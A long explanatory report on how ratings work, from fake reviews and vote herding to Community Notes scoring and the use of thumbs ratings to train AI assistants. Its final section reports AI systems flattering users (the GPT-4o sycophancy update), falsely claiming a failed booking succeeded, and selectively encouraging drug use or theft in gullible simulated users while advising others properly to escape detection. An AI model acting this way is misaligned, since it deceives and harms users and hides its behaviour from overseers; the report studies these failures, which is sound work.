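AI programs can now write a convincing review in seconds, which matters most on sites that let anyone post, where writing a plausible text was one of the few obstacles to faking a review. On Amazon, most of the cost of a bought review was the product itself, and sellers recruited only people with American accounts and a history of earlier reviews. A program that writes the text saves the reviewer some effort but doesn't provide an account or pay for the product.

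AI writing programs also make it harder to detect fake reviews by their wording. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine ones were more specific about spatial details. But the paid writers had never seen the hotels. A hotel owner could supply those details, for example by giving an AI program a floor plan.

Patterns in who reviews what may remain useful for detection longer than patterns in the text. Sellers who recruit in the same Facebook groups share reviewers, which links their products. Gandhi and colleagues report that a detection method using these links identified products with bought reviews with 86% accuracy on data not used to train it. Better writing doesn't hide the links, but sellers could hide them by using each account only once, which would cost more.

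Amazon and other sites now show shoppers short AI-written summaries of reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that these summaries give the sentiment of fake reviews more weight than that of genuine ones. It compares products sold by Amazon itself, which are unlikely to have bought reviews, with products whose reviews a review-checking service rates as less credible. If so, a seller's fake reviews can influence even shoppers who don't read the reviews themselves.

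## Voting and scoring methods built to track accuracy

Ratings would still have other faults if sites deleted every fake review. People copy earlier votes, a small number of votes can mislead by chance, and some raters judge better than others. Unhappy buyers often stay silent, and sometimes most voters are wrong or vote along political lines. Researchers and website designers have devised a method for each of these problems but have tested only some of the methods against an independent measure of quality.

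### Votes that follow earlier votes

The 2006 Music Lab experiment measured how much herding affects what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

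In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than in the group that saw no download counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Both the concentration and the variation were greater in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

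"Best" here means most popular among people who saw no download counts. That isn't an independent measure of quality, so the experiment can't show whether the counts lead people to worse music. But however one defines quality, if a song finishes third in one world and thirtieth in another, at least one of those positions must be a poor guide to how good it is.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a similar test on a real news discussion site. They randomly gave some new comments an artificial upvote or downvote and left others alone. The study covered 101,281 comments over five months, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013). An artificial upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Users tended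 to correct the artificial downvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, called the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's rating depends partly on which votes came first.

The researchers didn't need to measure the comments' quality because they chose which ones to upvote at random. The upvoted comments were no better on average than the others, so the extra 25% was entirely error. But the average comment received only about three ratings from 100 views, so a single artificial vote was a large addition. One such vote would probably matter much less to a product with 1,000 ratings.

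A website can reduce herding by hiding vote counts until a user has voted, or for the first few hours. Reddit lets moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments. The closest evidence for this method comes from the Music Lab participants who saw no counts, whose choices were more consistent, though they also saw the songs in random order. The second Music Lab experiment suggests that a site that hides the numbers but still lists the most popular comment first would keep some of the influence of earlier votes. Hiding counts also makes useful comments harder to find in a long thread. Neither experiment tested whether hiding counts brings votes closer to an independent quality measure.

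### Scores based on few votes

*How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) explains why two common-sense ways of ranking items by votes go wrong. The first subtracts downvotes from upvotes, as Stack Overflow does. An item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes then scores 1,000 and ranks above an item with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes, which scores 200 but has a higher approval rate (60% against 55%). The second ranks items by approval rate alone, which puts an item with two upvotes and no downvotes above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

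Miller recommends a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. It treats the votes as a random sample and finds the lowest true approval rate that could plausibly have produced them. If the true rate is p, the rate among n voters typically differs from it by √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's interval contains every p for which the observed rate, p̂, is within z times this distance, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for the lowest such p gives the Wilson lower bound:

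lower bound = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When every vote is positive, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), so five upvotes out of five give 5/8.84, or 0.57. For 180 upvotes out of 200, the full formula gives (0.9 + 0.0096 − 0.0427)/1.0192, or 0.85.

| Upvotes | Total votes | Approval rate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.57 |
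| 22 | 22 | 100% | 0.85 |
| 180 | 200 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 101 | 99% | 0.95 |

When items are ranked by the lower bound of the 95% Wilson score interval, one with only upvotes needs 22 of them to rank above one with 180 upvotes out of 200 votes. The usual standard error uses the observed share of upvotes, p̂, in place of the true share, p, so it would be zero for five upvotes out of five, wrongly implying that five votes leave no uncertainty.

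Miller's *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* extends the idea to star ratings. The formula adds one imaginary rating at each star level, calculates the average, and subtracts 1.65 standard errors. A kettle with five ratings, all five stars, scores 3.30. A kettle with 100 ratings, of which 70 are five stars, 15 four, 5 three, 3 two and 7 one, has a raw average of 4.38 and scores 4.12.

Miller reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted the Wilson bound, but gives no test of it against an independent quality measure. The bound corrects only for chance, which explained little of the gap between Amazon ratings and laboratory scores.

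The bound is also cautious, so it isn't the best way to guess which of two items is better. It ranks an item with 60 upvotes out of 100 (0.50) above one with three out of three (0.44). But if every approval rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely before anyone voted, the second item would have an 87% chance of being better liked. A site might still prefer the cautious order, because putting a bad item at the top affects many readers. This order hurts new items, which start at the bottom, where few people see them or vote on them.

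### Unequal raters and changing restaurants

The Wilson bound counts all votes equally. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) instead built a weighted average, using the Yelp ratings of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle. In their model, a diner's experience equals the restaurant's current quality, which can change every quarter, plus random error. The diner's rating also depends on how strict she is and how much she follows or resists earlier reviews. The researchers estimated all these influences from the ratings and used them to infer each restaurant's likely quality.

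Differences in reviewers' accuracy mattered little on Yelp, which gives an "elite" badge to prolific reviewers who write good reviews. Elite reviewers' ratings had a typical error of 0.93 stars, compared with 0.99 for other reviewers. The most accurate average weights each rating by one over the square of its typical error, so an elite reviewer's rating should count only about 12% more than another reviewer's.

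Herding was also small. Elite reviewers moved slightly toward earlier ratings, while others moved away from them. By the paper's estimates, a non-elite reviewer who had a three-star meal at a restaurant with a four-star reputation would give it about 2.9 stars. The pattern described in GfK MIR is the opposite, perhaps because Yelp awards its elite badge partly for reviews that other users like.

The age of the ratings mattered much more. The researchers estimated that a restaurant's quality typically changes by 0.12 or 0.13 stars a quarter. They put the yearly change at about half a star, seemingly by multiplying the quarterly figure by four. But the quarterly changes in their model are independent and partly cancel, so the yearly figure should be about a quarter of a star. Even so, an average that gives a six-year-old review full weight will lag behind the restaurant's current quality. For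 a restaurant with one review a month, the estimates imply that a review should lose half its weight about every nine months.

The adjusted average differed from Yelp's simple average by more than 0.15 stars for either 41% or 19% of restaurants, depending on how the researchers interpreted the fall in ratings as a restaurant gets older. If later diners are stricter, the simple average tends to understate quality and should be corrected upward, but if restaurants really get worse, it tends to overstate quality and should be corrected downward. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would need an outside measure, such as the same judges eating at the same restaurants several years apart.

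Dai and her co-authors had no independent measure of quality. The adjusted average tracked quality better in simulated data, but they had generated those data from their own model. They also surveyed 239 people, 86.6% of whom wanted recent reviews to count for more. That preference doesn't show that such weighting is more accurate. Bondi and colleagues' correction for strict and lenient film raters has better support, because it moved average ratings closer to festival awards.

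Giving recent reviews more weight also changes the effect of fake reviews. When researchers added a single unfairly low rating in one simulation, the adjusted average dropped further than the simple average but recovered faster. A seller who buys five-star reviews for a week would similarly gain more during that week and lose the gain sooner.

Amazon now also uses machine learning instead of a simple average to combine ratings, according to Dai and colleagues. It hasn't published the weights or any comparison with product tests. Anyone with both the displayed and raw ratings could check which agree better with Consumer Reports scores. Yelp may have a commercial reason to keep the simple average, because it sells advertisements to the restaurants it rates. The researchers note that a more complicated formula could lead to accusations of favouritism.

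### Buyers who leave no feedback

A weighted average still ignores everyone who didn't rate. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied this problem on eBay, where nearly all feedback is positive and unhappy buyers often leave none. Their measure divides a seller's positive feedback count by their total number of transactions, so each buyer who leaves no feedback lowers the score.

Suppose two sellers have each made 1,000 sales. The first has 600 positive and 5 negative comments, and the second has 400 positive and 3 negative. Positive comments make up 99.2% of the first seller's feedback and 99.3% of the second's, so the second looks slightly better. But the first seller received positive comments on 60% of its sales, and the second on 40%.

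Nosko and Tadelis also tested their measure in a controlled experiment, which Dai and colleagues summarise. When eBay's search results favoured sellers with higher scores, buyers were more likely to come back to the site. Return visits are recorded separately from feedback scores, so they provide an independent check, which is rare in a working market. However, they measure satisfaction and can miss hidden defects, because a buyer who doesn't know that a new phone charger is a fire hazard may still come back.

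Sellers also can't raise this score by inviting only happy customers to post reviews, though doing so can raise an ordinary average. The seller in the earlier example who did this would have received the same 24 positive reviews per 100 sales by inviting everyone, because leaving out unhappy customers doesn't add positive reviews. However, a seller could raise the score by sending happy buyers repeated reminders.

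Buyers can stay silent for other reasons too. They may rarely review a cheap cable but often review an antique clock, so a fair comparison needs sellers of similar goods. Only a site that handles the sale knows how many buyers stayed silent. A site without sales data, such as Yelp, could follow Miller's suggestion and count positive ratings per page view or download.

### When most voters are wrong

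All these methods assume that the typical voter is right, or at least that errors cancel out. Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, but most people who are asked whether it is Philadelphia say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Adding voters to this poll makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to recover the right answer by asking people what they think and what share of others will agree. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. RetailWire reports that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no" to a yes-or-no question, while the average prediction for that answer was 23%. "No" was therefore surprisingly popular, although it lost the vote.

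People who answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania have no reason to expect disagreement. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, and the actual number is lower than they predict.

The researchers show why votes alone can't do this, even when each voter also reports her confidence. They construct two questions with different correct answers but the same voter confidence and the same two-thirds share of yes votes. One asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't), and the other asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Voters know how common yes votes would be under each answer, but not which answer is correct. For Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% if it were not.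 For Columbia, the figures are 67% and 17%. Voters start out thinking yes is 58% likely for Philadelphia and 33% likely for Columbia.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

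Only the voters' predictions of the yes share distinguish the two questions. Each prediction falls between the two possible yes shares. For Philadelphia, these are 67% and 95%, and the true share is 67%, so the predictions are too high. For Columbia, they are 17% and 67%, and the true share is again 67%, so the predictions are too low.

Unlike most methods in this section, this one was easy to test against known answers. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and the market prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the 22.2% difference could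 be due to chance.

The surprisingly popular method reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but by only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a split close to 50:50, which leaves the majority's answer in place. The method was useful for art because experts and amateurs both know that expensive works are rare, and so guess low. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

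On Stack Overflow, the method could help if some voters recognise insecure code. Suppose the site asks whether an answer is safe, and 90% of voters say yes. If those voters expect 97% to say yes, and the 10% who see the flaw expect 85%, the average prediction is 95.8%. The real share is lower, so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. But if the 90% had predicted only 88%, the average would be 87.7% and the method would call the code safe. Small changes in voters' predictions can therefore reverse the result when few voters know the answer.

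The method can't reveal what nobody in the crowd knows, such as a car seat's crash performance. It also takes more effort than a single tap, and someone could promote an answer by deliberately predicting few votes for it. Prelec and his co-authors suggest paying people according to a formula that rewards honest predictions. Such payments are practical for a panel of dermatologists but less so for a shopping site.

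### Community Notes and votes split by viewpoint

On political questions, voters may approve of whatever helps their side. X (formerly Twitter) faces this problem with Community Notes, which volunteers write to correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not, and X shows it to everyone only if it scores well enough. If X simply counted votes, the larger or more active camp would decide which notes appear.

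X publishes its scoring method, which at its core fits this equation to all the ratings:

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is the same for everyone, and the rater term is higher for people who approve of most notes. The two viewpoints are numbers on a single scale. The program finds the viewpoints that best explain who approves of which notes, without being told who is on the left or the right, so two people who keep disagreeing end up at opposite ends. When a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

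To see why this rewards bridging (approval from people who usually disagree), suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater terms are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 90, all approve | 60, of whom 80% approve |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 10, none approve | 40, of whom 80% approve |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
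| Note viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.3 |

For the partisan note, the equation has to give 1 for one camp and 0 for the other. A note viewpoint of 0.5 produces exactly those values, so the note term is 0. Both camps like the bridging note equally, so viewpoint explains none of its approval and its note term is 0.3. The partisan note has more approval overall but a lower score, and 900 more supporters from the same camp would not change that.

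If only one camp rates a note, the equation fits the ratings equally well whether the note is good or just partisan. The program resolves this by penalizing large values, and in the published design the penalty is five times as heavy for the note term as for the viewpoint. If everyone with viewpoint +1 approved of a note and nobody else rated it, the note term would be about 0.08 and the note viewpoint about 0.42.

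### Accuracy, coverage and delay of notes

Bridging rewards agreement between the two camps, which can differ from accuracy. If both camps wrongly believed that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, a note saying so could score well. A true note that one camp refuses to accept would stay hidden. How well bridging tests accuracy therefore depends on how often the camps share a mistake and how often they disagree about facts.

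In the best-known accuracy check, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. The result covers only one subject, and it can't show by itself that the scoring method selects accurate notes, because most of the volunteers may write accurate notes to begin with. Testing the method would require the same check on notes that X kept hidden.

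Requiring agreement between opposing camps can keep accurate notes hidden. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X wasn't showing those notes to all users on 209 of the posts (74%). The share is probably lower for other posts, since elections are the kind of subject on which camps disagree most.

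More recent figures suggest that most notes never get a verdict. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes written by an AI program with notes written by people. Of the human notes, 18.02% reached the status "helpful", so X showed them, 4.13% reached "not helpful", and about 78% reached neither.

The successful human notes took a median of 5.90 hours to reach helpful status, by which time much of a post's audience may have already seen it. If half of the remaining viewers saw a post every four hours, a note that appeared after 5.90 hours would miss 64% of the post's viewers. Research cited in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that notes reduce engagement with misleading posts and their spread once X attaches them, so the delay limits how much they can help.

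### Notes written by AI

X now lets volunteers build AI programs that draft notes, which people then rate in the usual way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an article on the website Indicator whose headline reports that eight such programs were writing half of all notes. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and volunteers improve it through ratings and written suggestions.

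| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" | 18.02% | 13.07% |
| Reached "not helpful" | 4.13% | 1.12% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Median time to reach "helpful" | 5.90 hours | 7.38 hours |

These figures from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* don't clearly favour either the AI or the human writers. Raters rejected fewer of the AI notes, and the average scores were about the same. The AI notes reached helpful status less often, but the AI program tended to submit them at a bad time for attracting ratings, and the scoring method penalises notes with few ratings. The difference in speed was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054).

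The AI program had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers, even though its rate of 13.07% was below the human average. This can happen if a minority of skilled people write a large share of the human notes. The program also did better than 78.4% of people who had written at least 30 notes.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* is more positive, reporting that AI writers improved speed and increased the number of helpful notes. Its results can differ from the direct comparison without either being wrong, because it covers a different AI writer and later data, and counts the combined output of people and AI. More notes would address the coverage problem if there are enough volunteers to rate them.

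Both comparisons use the ratings that decide which notes X shows, so neither measures accuracy independently. This is a bigger problem with AI drafts, because a program can produce a fluent, neutral-sounding note with a wrong date or a source that doesn't support it. Raters with opposing views may approve such a note if they don't open the source, and the scoring method would then count their approval as agreement across viewpoints.

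## User ratings as a training signal for ChatGPT and other assistants

X uses ratings to choose among existing notes, but the developer of an AI assistant can use them to change what the assistant writes. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

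### How thumbs entered the update

OpenAI first fine-tunes a general language model on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then trains the model on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

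OpenAI published two accounts that week, which differ on how much user ratings mattered. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, more cautious account says that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

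OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed. The accounts support the claim that thumbs ratings contributed to the problem, but not the common claim that they caused it. OpenAI could have measured each change's effect by retraining the model with one change removed at a time, but neither account reports such a test.

A modest change in weights can change which reply training favors. In an invented example, a candid reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the total weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.73 to 0.71. Several changes that each took a little weight from the primary signal could together make training favor the flattering reply, although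 none would do so alone.

It is unclear whether this was OpenAI's first use of thumbs in training. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a post that collects reactions to the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who took the second account to mean that it was and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. The first account, however, describes thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI normally uses to shape its models. Both could be right if earlier models learned from thumbs less directly than through a separate reward signal.

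### The tests before release

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

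The company then had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it was not an independent measure of quality. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the model. Training had just pushed the model toward replies that earn a thumbs-up, so users would probably have approved of it whether it had become more useful or only more flattering. The expert testers came closer to an independent measure because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour.

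The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. In the first account, OpenAI said it was also revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

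Weighting long-term satisfaction should help when a user finds out later that the advice was bad. It does less for credence qualities, since a user who never learns that a reply was wrong will stay as satisfied as they were at first.

### Experiments with simulated users

The April update combined several changes, so experiments that vary only the feedback are better evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had run such an experiment five months earlier. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and chose their reactions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the next version on the best-rated and worst-rated replies. Their method needs only a good or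 bad label for each reply, so it can use thumbs ratings directly.

In one scenario, the user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Before training, the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable in most scenarios, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

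In these experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that only a small share of users were gullible and the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were gullible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and advised the others properly. An example with invented approval rates shows the incentive for this.

| Assistant's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the gullible 2% | Average approval |
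|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 95% | 11.7% |
| Harmful encouragement for the gullible only | 90% | 95% | 90.1% |

Targeting gullible users gains only 1.5 points over giving good advice, but it doesn't lower ratings from other users, so training keeps reinforcing it. The harm is also hard to find, because a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a gullible user.

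Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced harm in several scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training.

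The study used no real users. The researchers wrote the gullible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were easily led, and they concede that some scenarios were unrealistic. The study shows that training on thumbs ratings can produce targeted harm when some users reward it and the model can recognise them, but it doesn't show how many real users would. Recognising such users is becoming easier because an assistant with memory has more information about each user. The April update relied more on both thumbs ratings and memory.

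### How people rate flattering replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that help show whether ordinary people reward flattery. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either supported or criticised them. The table shows how the flattering replies changed people's answers.

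| | Scenarios, first experiment | Scenarios, second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

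Judging by the confidence interval for the live chat, the 9% gap in rated quality was about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person in the flattered group would therefore give a higher score than one in the criticised group about 59% of the time. Amazon stars identify the product with the better laboratory score 57% of the time, so approval in this experiment tracked flattery about as closely as stars track tested quality. A reward model trained on millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would easily pick up a tendency of that size.

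But the participants were choosing between extremes. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The real conflicts were ambiguous, so the critical model was probably unfair to some people, who had good reason to rate it lower. The scenarios are better evidence because the forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong. None of the three experiments included a balanced reply, which might close much of the gap.

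Users also seem unable to tell when a model is flattering them. Participants described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. So some of the supportive model's high ratings may have come from people who valued honesty and thought they were getting it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy. The flattering replies in the written scenarios came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the April update. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from several companies and found that they sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes where the forum had sided against the poster.

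Fluent writing can earn undeserved approval too. In an early test published in 2024, Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They also ran a small study in which 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with Stack Overflow's. The programmers preferred ChatGPT 35% of the time, partly because its answers were thorough and well written, and overlooked the errors in 39% of cases. The model is now several generations old, so the 52% is only of historical interest. Programmers may still have trouble spotting errors, though, because newer models write at least as fluently.

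### Thumbs in conversations that could harm the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to let it make decisions that depend on their own values. The lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the worst cases involving false beliefs, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, with words such as "CONFIRMED".

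Severe cases of that kind made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of harm. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

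Subject matter could account for part of the first result. People may thank an assistant more readily for help with a breakup than for help with a spreadsheet, and risky conversations are mostly personal. Another AI model classified the conversations, and the evidence for its accuracy is weaker than it seems. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

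Some users acted on what the assistant had told them. Some who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held the beliefs. A developer who waited a month before asking for a rating might therefore detect the harm from the messages, but would collect more praise from users who held false beliefs.

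### Learning from what users write

Users also react to replies in their next message, by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or saying thanks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these reactions in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations. One comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test models against each other, and the other, WildChat, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. In a hand-labelled sample, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

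In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written and more challenging on average than others. In the Arena data they were worse, and many were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, with users praising it when it complied. Rewarding every praised reply would therefore partly reward breaking those rules. Liu and colleagues report that simply promoting praised replies and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse.

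The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints was more useful. They had a stronger model rewrite criticised replies, with and without the user's complaint, and used the new replies as training examples. Including the complaint helped on a set of short test questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the disappointing results partly to how replies are judged. Researchers usually ask another AI model which of two replies is better, and that model may miss the fault the user complained about. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers,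 with and without simulated user feedback. They repeated the test with real complaints from public conversations.

| Share of problems fixed | Without the feedback | With the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers looked at the planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with the feedback. An AI judge shown both replies preferred the corrected one in just 54.6% of these cases, and otherwise preferred the uncorrected one or called a tie. Judges therefore undervalue feedback in at least some tests, perhaps including those in which it seemed useless.

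The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. The researchers knew what the planted errors were, and their automatic check of whether a reply had fixed them agreed well with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.81). Agreement was weak for real complaints (0.24). The check for those tested whether the new reply addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has just read it, whether or not the user was right.

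A complaint can also reflect taste rather than a mistake, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An AI model that sorted real complaints for the study judged that only 47.9% of them should affect replies to other people. A developer can't sort a thumbs-down this way because it gives no reason.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether models could use feedback to fix a reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tested whether training on feedback makes later replies better. Its method, which learns from users' written reactions and earlier conversations, outperformed strong alternatives on how well replies suited individual users. That measure rewards satisfying each user, so it can't show whether accuracy improved. The training used a fixed set of conversations, and according to the paper, a system that keeps learning as people use it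 should gain more. In the simulated experiments, this kind of repeated loop taught the model to deceive some users.

Companies have said little about how much they now use ratings from ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central part in training assistants, alongside artificial examples generated from written principles. Human feedback here includes ratings from paid annotators as well as ordinary users, so the statement doesn't show how much weight users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have.

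### Forum votes and public leaderboards

Before assistants had millions of users, developers borrowed approval from forums. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained early reward models partly on votes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They scored each answer as

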